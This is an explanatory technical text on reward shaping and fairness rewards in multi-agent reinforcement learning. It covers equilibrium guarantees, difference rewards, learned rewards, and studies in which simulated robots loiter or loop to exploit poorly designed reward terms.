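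A designer can easily apply this rule to the goal and forget the other ways an episode can end. Suppose the potential in the corridor is instead 2 × (5 − distance), so it rises from 2 at the start to 8 in the cell next to the goal. The designer sets it to zero at the goal. But bumping into the door frame beside the goal also ends the episode, without a reward, and the program leaves that final state with a potential of 8. Bumping into the frame on the fourth move is then worth 0.99⁴ × 8 − 2 = 5.68, while finishing is worth 4.85 − 2 = 2.85. If both final states have a potential of zero, bumping into the frame is worth −2, and finishing is better again.

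With this potential, the last step into the goal gives a reward of 5 − 8 = −3. The −8 only takes back progress rewards from earlier steps, though a designer may mistake it for a penalty for success and want to remove it. Using minus the distance to the goal as the potential avoids this apparent penalty, because that potential rises to zero at the goal by itself.

If an episode reaches a time limit and the learning method treats this as a truncation, the potential of the next state should stay as it is, because the estimated value of that state is already lower by the same amount, which cancels the potential.

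### The extension to several agents

A game usually has no single best policy, but *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) shows that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria. The proof holds the policies of all agents but one fixed. That agent then faces an ordinary one-learner problem, in which shaping lowers its return by Φ(s₀) whatever policy it follows. Shaping therefore doesn't change whether the agent can gain by switching policies. The same is true of every other agent, so the set of equilibria is unchanged. The result holds for any number of shaped agents, and each can have its own potential.

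Lu and colleagues independently proved the same result, along with a converse that any shaping term without the potential form changes the equilibria of some game. Their counterexample has three states, and one player decides everything. The player can go straight from the first state to the third or make a detour through the second. Suppose the direct move earns 0.5, the detour earns nothing, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 1 for every move forward, the direct route earns 1.5 and the detour earns 2, so the player now takes the detour.

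A guarantee that covers all games therefore requires the potential form. A term without that form may still be harmless in a particular game, as the negative-distance reward was in the corridor without an exit. Designers who can't use a potential have to check whether their term is harmless in their own task.

The guarantee also limits what potential-based shaping can do. A potential can help a team find good behaviour, but it can't add a goal that the original reward leaves out. Suppose the designers want an even split of the work for its own sake, but the original reward counts only deliveries. A fairness term in potential form would leave every unfair equilibrium in place, so a term meant to rule out those equilibria has to change the game.

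### How shaping can change which equilibrium a team reaches

Preserving the set of equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents will learn. In the earlier crate example, the robots earn 10 for lifting together and 1 for sweeping, and each should lift if its partner lifts more than two-sevenths of the time. Untrained robots that choose at random lift half the time, so they will tend to learn to lift.

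Now suppose the designer assigns a potential of 12 to the state in which both robots are sweeping. Sweeping together earns an extra 12 at first, and the next step, which ends the episode, takes the 12 away. Robots that have just started learning don't yet expect this deduction, so sweeping together seems worth 13 to them, and lifting seems better only if the partner lifts more than about 55% of the time. Both therefore begin to sweep more. Once they have learned about the deduction, sweeping together is worth 1 again, but by then both robots hardly ever lift. Neither can gain by switching alone, so they stay in the worse of the two equilibria, even though the shaping changed neither equilibrium.

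Devlin and Kudenko tested this effect in a small coordination game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe route, which always earns 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents choose between actions a and b, and get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. The safe route is also one, as long as agent 2 would be unpredictable enough on the risky route. (If agent 1 could guess its choice more than 95% of the time, the risky route would be worth more than 9.)

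Each kind of team trained 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to a match, they always learned to match, and after only 2,000 episodes they were more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became. Agents whose potential was highest at a mismatch never learned to match, but they settled on the safe route rather than on mismatching. They did so after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle. A designer who looked only at how quickly training settled would therefore have preferred the harmful potential to no shaping.

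For comparison, a fourth set of agents received ordinary bonuses for entering states, including 10 for taking the risky route and 30 for a mismatch. Mismatching then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and matching earned 10 + 10 = 20, and the agents learned to mismatch. With a mismatch bonus below 20, matching would still have earned more. The experiment therefore confirms both results, although in a game with six states and two actions per agent.

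### When individual plans conflict

Devlin and Kudenko's *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016) examined plans as a source of useful potentials. Two agents had to collect six flags in a grid of seven rooms and then go to a goal. When both had arrived, each received 100 points for every flag the team had collected. A planning program wrote a list of steps for each agent, and the agent's potential rose with each step it completed. The potential was zero at the goal, as the end condition requires.

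In one version, the planner coordinated the two agents by assigning two flags to agent 1 and the other four to agent 2, and the teams learned to collect all six consistently. In another, each agent had a plan made as if it were alone, so both planned to collect all six. Each agent could see only its own position and the flags it had picked up. Once one agent took a flag, the other could no longer complete its plan and received no further progress rewards.

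The agents with conflicting plans usually still collected every flag, but agent 1 went straight to the goal and left the flags to agent 2. Because the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum and agent 1's plan started and ended at a potential of zero, following the plan earned it no more shaping in total than ignoring it, apart from the effects of delay that discounting already counts. Both agents received the full team reward, but later. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, 600 points are worth 444 if they arrive after 30 steps and 363 if they arrive after 50.

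Even so, teams with conflicting plans did better than teams without shaping. The researchers tried several ways of closing the remaining gap:

- With competing rewards, agent 1 did start collecting flags. But both agents then headed for the goal after two or three flags, because they couldn't rely on finding the next one, and teams no longer collected all six.
- Starting every Q-value at 600, the maximum reward, made the agents try more alternatives. This helped most teams, though for those with individual plans the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). With twelve flags, training became so slow that the researchers completed only one run.
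- Plans of four flags per agent, with only two in common, also helped. But someone has to coordinate such plans in advance, which is what individual planning was meant to avoid.

On a map with twelve flags, adding a third agent made the conflicts easier to resolve. The third agent started in the middle, so most flags were now clearly closest to one agent. The harm from conflicting plans therefore depends on the layout as well as the plans.

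### Changing the potential or its weight

The plan-based potential of a state can vary, because an agent that leaves its plan keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited. This way, the agent is not penalized for exploring. Devlin and Kudenko had shown in 2012 that both guarantees, for one learner and for games, also hold for potentials that change during training.

The potentials in the telescoping sum cancel only if the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. If a state's potential was 3 on arrival and the designer raises it to 5 before the agent leaves, the program should still subtract 3. Subtracting the new value would leave a penalty of 2. Exploration bonuses that shrink raise the same problem.

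Murphy describes two further extensions. The first gives potentials to actions as well as states, so a designer can express advice such as "turn left here". The middle terms still cancel, but the potential of the first state and first action remains. Because the agent chooses its first action, this remaining term can change how the actions rank. To keep the original ranking, the program has to add the potential back when it compares actions.

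The other extension multiplies the shaping reward by a weight that can differ between states and actions, so that training can reduce the influence of unhelpful shaping. With unequal weights, the rewards around a loop may no longer cancel exactly. If a move forward adds 3 at full weight and the move back subtracts 3 at half weight, each round trip gains 1.5, and the agent is again rewarded for looping. The designer has to rely on the method that sets the weights to prevent this.

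### Difference rewards and rewards for helping

Potentials guide agents through time. Difference rewards deal with another problem, which is that a shared reward tells an agent little about its own contribution. They grew out of work on "collective intelligence" by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in the late 1990s. Each agent i receives

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned without agent i, or with a fixed default action in its place. In the flag task, if agent 2 collects all six flags and agent 1 none, the shared reward is 600 for each. The difference reward is 600 for agent 2 and 0 for agent 1.

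In a game with a single decision, G₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what agent i does, so subtracting it from the shared reward doesn't change how agent i ranks its actions, and the equilibria stay the same. The signal is clearer because much of the variation caused by other agents cancels out. However, calculating G₋ᵢ requires working out what would have happened without agent i. Devlin and Kudenko note that the collective-intelligence approach needs knowledge of the reward function or of all agents' actions, which is often unavailable.

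The guarantee weakens over a sequence of decisions if the program recalculates G₋ᵢ from the current state. An agent's earlier actions helped produce that state, so the agent can lower G₋ᵢ. Suppose a team of warehouse robots earns 10 per step with or without robot A, so robot A's difference reward is 0. Robot A then moves the only cart to a place no other robot can reach. The team now earns 8 per step with robot A and would earn 3 without it. Robot A's difference reward has risen to 5 per step, while the team's reward has fallen by 2.

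Rewards for assisting a teammate can go wrong in the same way as rewards for progress. If two robots get 1 point each time one hands a parcel to the other, they can pass it back and forth forever. With one handover per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 100, compared with a delivery bonus of 5. A potential that depends on who holds the parcel and where removes the incentive to do this, because handing the parcel back cancels the gain from handing it over. The robots may then discover useful handovers sooner, but they will still prefer to deliver alone if that earns more under the original reward.

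### Learning the progress term from rankings

All of these methods need a designer who can supply a potential or a comparison. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce the reward. Training alternates between the agents, which learn from the network's rewards, and the network, which learns from pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour to give a higher total to the one that earned more of the original reward. The network gives a reward at every step, even if the original reward is rare.

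They prove that the learned reward keeps the same Nash equilibria if it ranks all of an agent's possible trajectories (the full sequences of states and actions in an episode) in the same order as the original. If the other agents' policies are again fixed and nothing is random, each policy of the remaining agent leads to exactly one trajectory, and its best policy is the one whose trajectory ranks highest. Any reward with the same ranking therefore has the same best policy.

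This argument fails when outcomes are random, because averages depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose a safe plan always earns 4, while a gamble earns 10 with a probability of 30% and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns 3 on average, so the safe plan is better. A learned reward of 1 for the safe plan, 10 for a successful gamble and 0 for a failed one keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but it makes the gamble worth three times as much as the safe plan on average.

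The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the trained policies choose their actions partly at random. Training also encourages the network to reproduce the order but doesn't ensure that it does, and it compares stretches of only 16 steps. In most tests the original reward arrived every 20 steps, so some stretches contained no reward. The theorem motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that a trained team has kept its equilibria.

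The method did well when rewards were rare. Abboud and Gal tested it with 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach one destination after another on a crowded 20 × 20 grid. Agents using it collected more of the original reward than agents with no shaping or with a distance potential, most clearly with 16 and 32 agents. The method had no advantage when the original reward arrived at every step. The distance potential was also a fairly weak baseline, since it used grid distance on a map where obstacles filled 30% of the cells.

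The agents in these tests had the same problem as the bicycle. The original reward gave an agent 0.01 whenever it moved onto a point along its planned path. An agent could step back and forth and collect this on half of its moves, earning about 1.28 over an episode of 256 steps. Moving steadily along the path could earn up to 2.56, so going back and forth wasn't the best policy, but agents that kept blocking each other could get stuck in it. The network's training data then consisted mostly of this behaviour, with few examples of the rewards for better behaviour, which made it harder for the agents to stop. Making the agents explore more reduced the problem.

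## Fairness rewards and loitering in multi-robot navigation

Potential-based shaping can't add fairness as a new goal, so designers who want the work split evenly need a fairness term that changes which behaviour is best. Robots can then raise their fairness score without helping anyone, for example by moving in circles until they have all travelled the same distance.

*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) added a fairness term to the reward of a simulated navigation team. With five robots, the team became fairer and travelled less. In crowded settings, the robots loitered.

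### The task and the reward

A team of robots starts at random positions in an area with obstacles and as many goals as robots, and each robot has to end up at a different goal. Each robot controls its acceleration and observes its own position and velocity, the two nearest goals, and how close any robot is to each of those goals. It also receives information about its surroundings through a neural network that passes messages between nearby robots. The learning algorithm is a version of InforMARL, a navigation method from *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Intelligent Information Aggregation* (2022).

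At each training step, a robot receives

R = −d + λ tanh(F − τ₀) + ρG − κC.

- d is the robot's distance to the goal that the training program has assigned to it.
- λ tanh(F − τ₀) is the fairness term.
- G is the goal reward. The robot receives it once, because ρ is 1 only on the step when it first reaches its assigned goal.
- C is the collision penalty, and κ is 1 on steps with a collision.

F is the inverse coefficient of variation of the distances that the robots have travelled so far in the episode, which is the mean distance divided by the standard deviation. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every robot in the team gets the same F. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, which keeps the fairness term between −λ and λ. The term is a penalty when F is below τ₀ and a reward when F is above it. Aloor and colleagues don't give the values of λ, τ₀ or G.

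A robot that reaches its goal stays there, and the episode ends when all the robots have arrived or time runs out.

### Four ways to train the team

Robots trained without assigned goals clustered around the same few, so the training program had to decide which goal each robot's distance reward referred to. The study compares four models:

- RA assigns goals at random at the start of each episode.
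- OA ("optimal") chooses the assignment with the smallest total distance.
- FA ("fair") chooses the assignment in which the longest distance is as short as possible.
- FA+FR uses the fair assignment and adds the fairness reward. The other three models have no fairness reward.

In an example with two robots and two goals, robot A is 1 metre from goal X and 4 metres from goal Y, while robot B is 4 metres from X and 6 metres from Y. OA sends A to X and B to Y, for a total of 7 metres, but B travels six times as far as A. FA sends A to Y and B to X, so each robot travels 4 metres and the total rises to 8 metres.

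OA and FA repeat this calculation at every step from the robots' current positions, so they compare the distances still to go, while F compares the distances already travelled. In the tests, the robots receive no assigned goals or rewards, and each picks its goal using what it learned in training.

### What the fairness reward added

Aloor and colleagues trained every model with three robots, then tested each one for 100 episodes at each of four team sizes, keeping the area the same size. Each cell of the table gives the median fairness F, followed by the median total distance the team travelled.

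| Robots | RA | OA | FA | FA+FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.84 / 4.42 | 1.86 / 4.08 | 2.11 / 4.06 | 2.09 / 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.50 / 6.67 | 1.36 / 5.47 | 1.58 / 5.81 | 1.71 / 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.38 / 9.42 | 1.16 / 7.40 | 1.35 / 7.64 | 1.40 / 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.32 / 13.79 | 1.05 / 10.04 | 1.30 / 10.58 | 1.30 / 11.68 |

None of these teams comes close to splitting the distance evenly. An F of 1.30 means the standard deviation of the distances is 77% of their mean.

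The study's main result is that, averaged over the four team sizes, FA+FR is 21% fairer than OA and its robots travel only 7% further. These figures combine the effects of the fair assignment (FA) and the fairness reward (FR). Averaged the same way, FA alone is 17.5% fairer than OA and its robots travel 3.6% further, so most of the gain in fairness came from the assignment.

Comparing FA+FR with FA isolates the fairness reward, whose effect depended on team size. With three robots, it made almost no difference. With five, F rose from 1.58 to 1.71 and the distance fell from 5.81 to 5.60, so the reward improved both. With seven, F rose by 4% and the distance by 6%. With ten, F stayed at 1.30 while the distance rose by 10%, from 10.58 to 11.68, and the share of robots reaching a goal fell slightly, from 96.6% to 95.6%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since retraining could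 produce slightly different models.

A high F can also accompany poor performance. With ten robots, the random model (RA) had the highest fairness of the four models, but its robots travelled the furthest and only 79% of them reached a goal. In an example episode with three robots, RA scored 6.50 on fairness and left one goal uncovered, while OA scored 3.45 and covered all three. Distance also has to be read alongside the success rate. The Fair-Efficient Network, an earlier method that Aloor and colleagues ran for comparison, had a shorter travel distance than FA+FR largely because only 10% of its robots reached a goal.

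In another task, robots that had again been trained in teams of three had to spread out in a circle around a landmark. With ten robots, adding the fairness reward to FA (FA+FR) cut the distance travelled from 10.64 to 6.37 and raised the share of robots that succeeded from 82.8% to 98.9%. F, which is higher when the outcome is fairer, rose from 1.03 to 1.16. When five robots used the same models to form a line, the fairness reward cut the distance from 13.16 to 8.06 but also lowered F from 1.70 to 1.42.

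### Loitering in crowds

In tests with more robots, obstacles and walls, Aloor and colleagues observed robots moving around the goals to even out the distances. They write that the FA+FR robots loitered deliberately, earning a higher fairness reward to make up for the lack of an early goal reward. They had not expected the fairness term to work against the task. When they introduce the metric, they write that it "does not directly conflict with the goal reward", because all the robots share the aim of reaching the targets. They list the loitering as a limitation and recommend balancing the sizes of the rewards more carefully.

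The study doesn't count how often robots loitered, but the distances they travelled are consistent with loitering. Crowding forces detours even without loitering, but in teams of seven and ten, FA+FR robots travelled farther than FA robots, which faced the same crowding and had the same information about the goals.

The word "deliberately" is harder to support. The robots received no rewards during the tests, so they must have learned to loiter in training, where there were only three robots. Three-robot teams trained with the fairness reward finished just as quickly as those trained without it, so loitering can't have been common in those teams. It may have been worthwhile only in certain situations, such as when other robots blocked the way to a goal, and these are more common among ten robots.

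### How walking further raises fairness

A simplified model, which is not part of the study, shows why the reward could teach robots to loiter. The first of its two parts concerns the distances.

Suppose three robots' shortest routes to their goals are 2, 3 and 4 metres long. The robots can then travel equal distances only if the first two go further than they need to, for example 4 metres each. This wastes effort without shortening the third robot's route.

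Robots don't have to go that far to raise F:

| Distances walked | F |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| 3, 3, 4 (the robot with the shortest route adds a metre) | 7.07 |
| 3, 4, 5 (every robot adds a metre) | 4.90 |
| 2, 3, 5 (the robot with the longest route adds a metre) | 2.67 |

If every robot travels an extra metre, the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same, so F rises even though the gaps between the robots haven't narrowed. A team could therefore raise F by learning to circle, without knowing which robot has travelled furthest. This matters because a robot's observations don't include the distances travelled. A policy with some memory could estimate its own robot's distance, but hardly those of robots far away.

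The last row shows that this fails if the robots that circle are the ones that have already walked furthest, because F then falls. In a crowd, the robots that have to search longest for a free goal are likely to be among those that have walked furthest. That could explain why ten robots with the fairness reward walked 10% further without becoming any fairer.

### When waiting beats finishing

The second part of the model concerns time. A robot receives the fairness reward at every step but the goal reward only once. Say a robot at distance d from its goal could finish immediately, and call the current fairness payment f. If finishing ends the payments, the robot can choose between

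- finishing now, worth G, and
- waiting one step and then finishing, worth f − d + γG.

Waiting is better when

f − d > (1 − γ)G.

If nothing changes, the same comparison holds at the next step, so the robot keeps waiting until the time limit is near.

The InforMARL paper uses a goal reward of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99 in a similar task, which makes the right-hand side 0.05. With λ = 0.5 and τ₀ = 1.5, a fairness of 2.05 gives a fairness reward of f = 0.25. A robot waiting 0.1 from its goal then receives 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 per step, three times the threshold for waiting to be worthwhile. Waiting forever would be worth 15, compared with 5 for finishing. Waiting for 25 steps and then finishing would be worth 7.22, with 3.33 from waiting and 3.89 from the delayed goal reward.

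The robot would finish at once if it were more than 0.2 from its goal, if the goal reward were above 15, or if the discount factor were 0.95. The model therefore predicts loitering close to a goal, where the distance penalty is small. It also explains how a fairness term whose formula does not include the goals can compete with the goal reward, since reaching the goal can end the fairness rewards.

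The paper doesn't specify whether its implementation keeps giving the fairness reward to a robot that has arrived while the others are still moving. If it does, most robots have no reason to delay arriving, but the last one still does, because its arrival ends the episode and so stops the reward.

The incentive to loiter also depends on robots receiving the goal reward only once. In the InforMARL task, robots apparently received 5 at every step they spent at their goals, since the reported total rewards are far too large for one-time rewards. A reward of 5 per step forever has a discounted value of 500, so a robot would gain nothing by loitering for 0.15 per step.

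### Changing when the robots earn the fairness reward

One repair is to give the fairness reward only once, at the end of the episode. Waiting then earns nothing and delays the goal reward. But walking further can still be worthwhile. In the example with routes of 2, 3 and 4, suppose the robot with the shortest route walks an extra metre, which takes one step and keeps it about 0.1 from its goal. This costs 0.15, made up of 0.05 for the delay and 0.1 for the distance. With λ = 0.5 and τ₀ = 1.5, the rise in F from 3.67 to 7.07 adds only 0.013 to the final payment, because tanh has almost levelled off. With τ₀ = 4 it adds 0.66, and the detour is worth it. (If the robot received the fairness reward at every step, even a gain of 0.013 would pay for the detour after 12 steps.)

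A designer could also reward only improvements in fairness. If the robots aren't penalized when fairness falls, they can collect reward repeatedly by lowering and raising it, much as the bicycle did. A team that moves its fairness term back and forth between 0.1 and 0.25 gains 0.15 on every rise. If falls are penalized as much as rises are rewarded, the changes form a telescoping sum equal to the final fairness minus the initial fairness. Apart from discounting, this is the same as a single reward at the end, except that robots get feedback earlier. Walking in circles to even out the distances can still increase the total reward. Turning the term into proper potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end, would remove that gain, but it would also remove any lasting incentive to be fair.

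The remaining option is to use only the fair assignment, as FA does. With f = 0, the left-hand side of the waiting condition is never positive, so a robot always does better to finish. FA accounted for most of the fairness gain in the navigation tests and added less distance than FA+FR. Liu and colleagues also bring fairness in through task assignment. However, an assignment based on the remaining distances can't make up for a detour a robot has already taken, and FA did badly at forming large circles. With five robots, the fairness reward improved on FA in both fairness and distance, so dropping it can make both worse.

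### Separating fairness from navigation

Asano, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, measure fairness by delay instead. A robot's delay is its travel time minus the time it would have needed if the other robots hadn't been in the way, and the team is fairer when the delays have a smaller variance. Robots with routes of 2, 3 and 4 metres and no delays are already perfectly fair by this measure, so travelling further wouldn't improve their fairness.

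Delays can also become equal because punctual robots arrive later. If two robots arrive on time and a third is 3 steps late, the variance of their delays is 2, and it falls to zero if the first two each wait 3 steps. The method therefore splits each robot's policy into two modules with separate rewards, rather than rewarding low variance directly. A navigation module selects how the robot moves, and a filter determines whether it may move.

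The navigation module gets 3 for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a crash and loses 0.1 per step. It receives nothing for fairness, so it can't profit from circling. The filter receives a reward only when it stops its robot. With a single neighbour, the reward is

0.5 × (p′ − p) × b/p′ − 0.1 × p/p′.

Here p is the robot's own "patience", an estimate of how much it has lost by making way for others, and p′ is its neighbour's patience. The benefit b measures how much better the neighbour's next move is than it would have been if every robot had been free to move. This comparison is the "counterfactual" in the method's name.

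For example, a robot with a patience of 1 meets a neighbour with a patience of 3, and stopping would give the neighbour a benefit b of 0.4. The filter's reward for stopping is 0.133 − 0.033 = 0.10. If stopping doesn't help the neighbour, b is zero and the reward is −0.033. Even when stopping helps, the robot's own patience grows while it waits, and the reward falls to zero once that patience reaches 2. If the robot has the higher patience, the reward for stopping is negative.

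Asano and colleagues tested teams of 8, 12 and 16 robots on maps with 25 or 50 obstacles. The robots either started scattered across the map or had to cross it from corner to corner, which forced them to make way for each other in the middle. The table compares the full method with a team that used only the navigation module in four of the twelve settings.

| Setting | Version | Success | Variance of delays | Mean delay |
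|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 robots, spread out, 25 obstacles | Navigation only | 98.6% | 13.3 | 1.26 |
| | With filter | 98.0% | 5.63 | 1.25 |
| 16 robots, spread out, 25 obstacles | Navigation only | 75.8% | 20.9 | 2.86 |
| | With filter | 77.8% | 22.0 | 3.02 |
| 12 robots, from the corners, 25 obstacles | Navigation only | 77.6% | 133.9 | 25.2 |
| | With filter | 86.4% | 74.6 | 19.5 |
| 16 robots, from the corners, 50 obstacles | Navigation only | 4.0% | 325 | 33.0 |
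| | With filter | 9.2% | 273 | 31.1 |

The filter lowered the variance of delays in ten of the twelve settings. With twelve robots starting from the corners, it also reduced the average delay, so the gain in fairness didn't come from delaying every robot. In the most crowded setting, both versions usually failed, and the delay figures are less reliable there because they cover only successful episodes. Asano and colleagues explain that robots packed into a small area have few safe moves, so stopping one robot does little to help the others.

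A further test supports rewarding only useful stops. The researchers set the benefit to 1 in every case, so that the filter could earn points for stopping whether or not this helped. With twelve robots, the time until the last robot arrived rose from 50.7 to 58.0 steps and the variance rose from 74.6 to 99.5, so the filter with the true benefit was both faster and fairer.

### Counting completed work instead of movement

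Leaving movement out of the fairness measure can also prevent levelling down by walking. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) does this in a simulated hospital, where three agents with different skills have to resuscitate a patient. The agents fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions and give rescue breaths. An agent's workload is the number of task steps it has completed, so neither moving nor standing idle counts. The method requires Jain's index of these workloads to reach a target, and enforces this requirement with an adaptive multiplier like the one for a cap on collisions.

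Without a fairness penalty, the agents completed the resuscitation in 83% of episodes, with a Jain's index of 0.33, the lowest possible value for three agents when at least one works. This means that one agent did practically everything. A fixed penalty with a weight of 30 raised success to 90% and the index to 0.47. The adaptive method, with a target of 0.85, reached a success rate of 86% and an index of 0.93.

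The comparison doesn't show why the adaptive method had a much larger effect than the fixed weight. The adaptive multiplier rose to its limit of 20, which is less than the fixed weight of 30, so the adaptation or some other difference in how the two methods apply the penalty must matter more than the multiplier's final size. For a target of 0.75, Ekpo and colleagues also report that 99% of episodes met the target but that the average index was 0.67. The two figures can't describe the same episodes, because the average would then be at least 0.74.

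Some designers leave fairness out of the reward, as Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) did in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*. They trained simulated aircraft to fly through narrow corridors, with rewards for spacing, progress and arrival, and penalties for conflicts and for taking the stages in the wrong order. Their four performance measures don't include fairness either.

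A study can also measure fairness without rewarding it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) trains agents only to complete as many tasks as possible in total, then records how many tasks each of 10,000 agents completed and how long each had to stand still. On a map of Berlin, 0.6% of the agents (about 60) completed no task in 2,500 steps, and on a map of Paris, 0.3% (about 30) completed none. These agents are too few to noticeably affect the team's total.

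## A five-part reward for robots that find and serve tasks

In the navigation tests by Aloor and colleagues, most of the gain in fairness came from choosing each robot's goal fairly, not from rewarding even distances. Liu and colleagues build on that work, and fairness affects their reward only through the choice of goals. Their robots must also find and work on their tasks, so the reward has five parts: exploring, approaching the assigned task, making progress on it, finishing it and avoiding collisions.

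### Assigning the tasks

A team of robots starts in a square area with walls, obstacles and as many tasks as robots. Each robot serves one task, and each task has a workload and an importance weight. A robot learns of a task only when the task comes within its sensing range or when other robots pass on the information. The robots have different skills, and a robot with a skill of 0.5 for a task reduces the workload half as fast as a robot with a skill of 1.

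At the start of each training episode, a program that knows where everything is decides which robot should serve which task. It uses a method named after Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who published it in 1959 in a study of betting. In economics, the Eisenberg–Gale program divides goods among buyers with fixed budgets. Here the tasks are the buyers, their importance weights are the budgets, and the robots are the goods. A task's utility from a robot at distance d is

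u = 0.97ᵈ × skill,

and the program picks the one-to-one assignment with the largest sum of w × log u over all tasks, where w is the task's weight.

If all the weights are equal, maximising the sum of logarithms also maximises the product of utilities, which favours balanced assignments. Suppose distances don't matter, robot A has a skill of 0.9 for pallets and 0.5 for boxes, and robot B has a skill of 0.5 for pallets and 0.2 for boxes.

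| Assignment | Skills used | Sum | Product | Time to clear a workload of 1 at each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to pallets, B to boxes | 0.9 and 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 and 5 |
| A to boxes, B to pallets | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2 and 2 |

A program that maximised total skill would select the first row, but the Eisenberg–Gale program selects the second. The team also finishes sooner with the second row, because it has to wait for its slowest task. If the pallets had a weight of 3, the products would be 0.9³ × 0.2 = 0.146 for the first row and 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.063 for the second, so the Eisenberg–Gale program would assign A to the pallets.

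The logarithm doesn't balance distances in the same way. Since log(0.97ᵈ) = d × log 0.97, with equal weights the program counts only the total distance, however unevenly the robots share it. Distance also has little effect, since crossing the seven-robot map from corner to corner lowers a task's utility by only 11%.

Liu and colleagues therefore use each task's utility divided by its weight to calculate F and Jain's index across tasks rather than robots, so a team can score well even if one robot does most of the driving. They leave fairness among robots, for example in battery use, to future work.

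### The five terms

The table gives each robot's rewards. Liu and colleagues set the constants η₀, k, R_arr, κ, R_comp and C by hand and don't publish their values.

| Term | Formula | Can a robot collect it repeatedly? | Is it bounded per episode? | Does the total depend on time spent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | η₀e^(−kt) for discovering a new task at time t | Once per task | Yes | Only on how early the discovery comes |
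| Fair assignment | −(distance to the assigned task), plus R_arr on arrival | Distance at every step, arrival once | Gains yes, losses only by the episode's length | Yes |
| Progress | κ × skill × Δt while serving the task | At every step of service | Yes, by κ × workload | No |
| Completion bonus | R_comp when the workload reaches zero | Once | Yes | No |
| Collision penalty | −C for a collision | At every collision | Only by the episode's length | Indirectly |

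The whole team learns from the sum of all the robots' rewards.

The fairness term is a distance penalty with an arrival bonus. It doesn't contain F or any other measure of evenness, so robots can't raise it by moving in circles, as they could with the fairness reward that led to loitering. Robots also can't collect the progress reward repeatedly, as the bicycle could, because they can't undo work and do it again. Each task therefore yields κ times its workload once, whichever robot serves it. Only discounting favours the more skilled robot. For a workload of 10, with κ = 1, one unit of time per step and γ = 0.99, a robot with a skill of 1 earns a discounted 9.56 over 10 steps, and one with a skill of 0.5 earns 9.10 over 20 steps.

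All the positive rewards are therefore capped, and only penalties can accumulate without limit. If an episode ends only when the tasks are finished or time runs out, robots cannot increase their total reward by waiting.

That conclusion depends on how the program handles the completion bonus. Liu and colleagues describe a reward for finishing a task, but their formula gives R_comp whenever the workload is zero, so a program that followed it literally would give the bonus again at every later step. With seven robots, six finished tasks would then add 6 × R_comp per step until the seventh was finished. If finishing the seventh ended the episode, the team would do better to leave it undone. A designer can rule this out by checking that the total completion reward never exceeds seven bonuses.

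Exploring can still conflict with the distance penalty. If a robot leaves its assigned task for ten steps, at an average distance of 0.5, the penalty reduces the team's reward by 5. The search is worthwhile only if it leads to discoveries that add more than 5, and the exploration bonus shrinks over time. With k = 0.05, for example, it halves every 14 steps.

### Results and ablation

Liu and colleagues compared the learned policies with central programs that see the whole map. With seven robots, the central Eisenberg–Gale assignment had an F of 1.91, compared with 1.45 for an assignment that maximised total skill and 1.51 for one that minimised the longest distance. The completion times of the latter two were 6.65 and 7.07, more than twice the Eisenberg–Gale assignment's 3.03, probably because they left some tasks with poorly matched robots. Liu and colleagues define completion time as a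 number of steps, but these values must be in another unit. The fairness comparison is somewhat biased towards the Eisenberg–Gale program, since F uses the same utilities and weights that the program optimises.

The trained robots, which saw only their surroundings, came close to the central Eisenberg–Gale result. To find out which terms mattered, Liu and colleagues retrained the team with parts of the reward removed or replaced (an ablation). One version replaced the fair assignment with a simpler term that penalised the distance from each task to the closest robot, which gave the robots an incentive to spread out but not to match their skills to the tasks. Another version removed the exploration bonus.

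| Reward, 7 robots | Time | Distance | F | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.75 | 10.50 | 1.91 | 0.755 |
| Simple distance shaping | 3.62 | 12.08 | 1.895 | 0.737 |
| No exploration bonus | 2.72 | 10.37 | 1.83 | 0.737 |

Replacing the fair assignment with simple distance shaping made the team 32% slower and its routes 15% longer, but lowered F by less than 1%. In this test, the "fairness" term mostly improved speed. However, the version with distance shaping apparently also lacked the progress reward, which may explain part of the slowdown.

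Removing the exploration bonus made the team about 1% faster and lowered F by 4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that without the bonus, robots commit too early to the first tasks they find. That would be an unusual case of an exploration term helping fairness. The bonus mattered more than the fair assignment when fairness was measured by F, but the two mattered equally when it was measured by Jain's index. Each measure can be calculated from the other for a single episode, but not for averages over many episodes.

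The team's regret shows a larger weakness. Regret here is the difference between the central program's best sum of w × log u and the sum the trained robots achieved. It rose from 0.08 with 3 robots to 3.99 with 7, 6.2 with 10 and 9.88 with 15, partly because the sum covered more tasks. Regret per task was 0.03, 0.57, 0.62 and 0.66, so performance worsened most between 3 and 7 robots.

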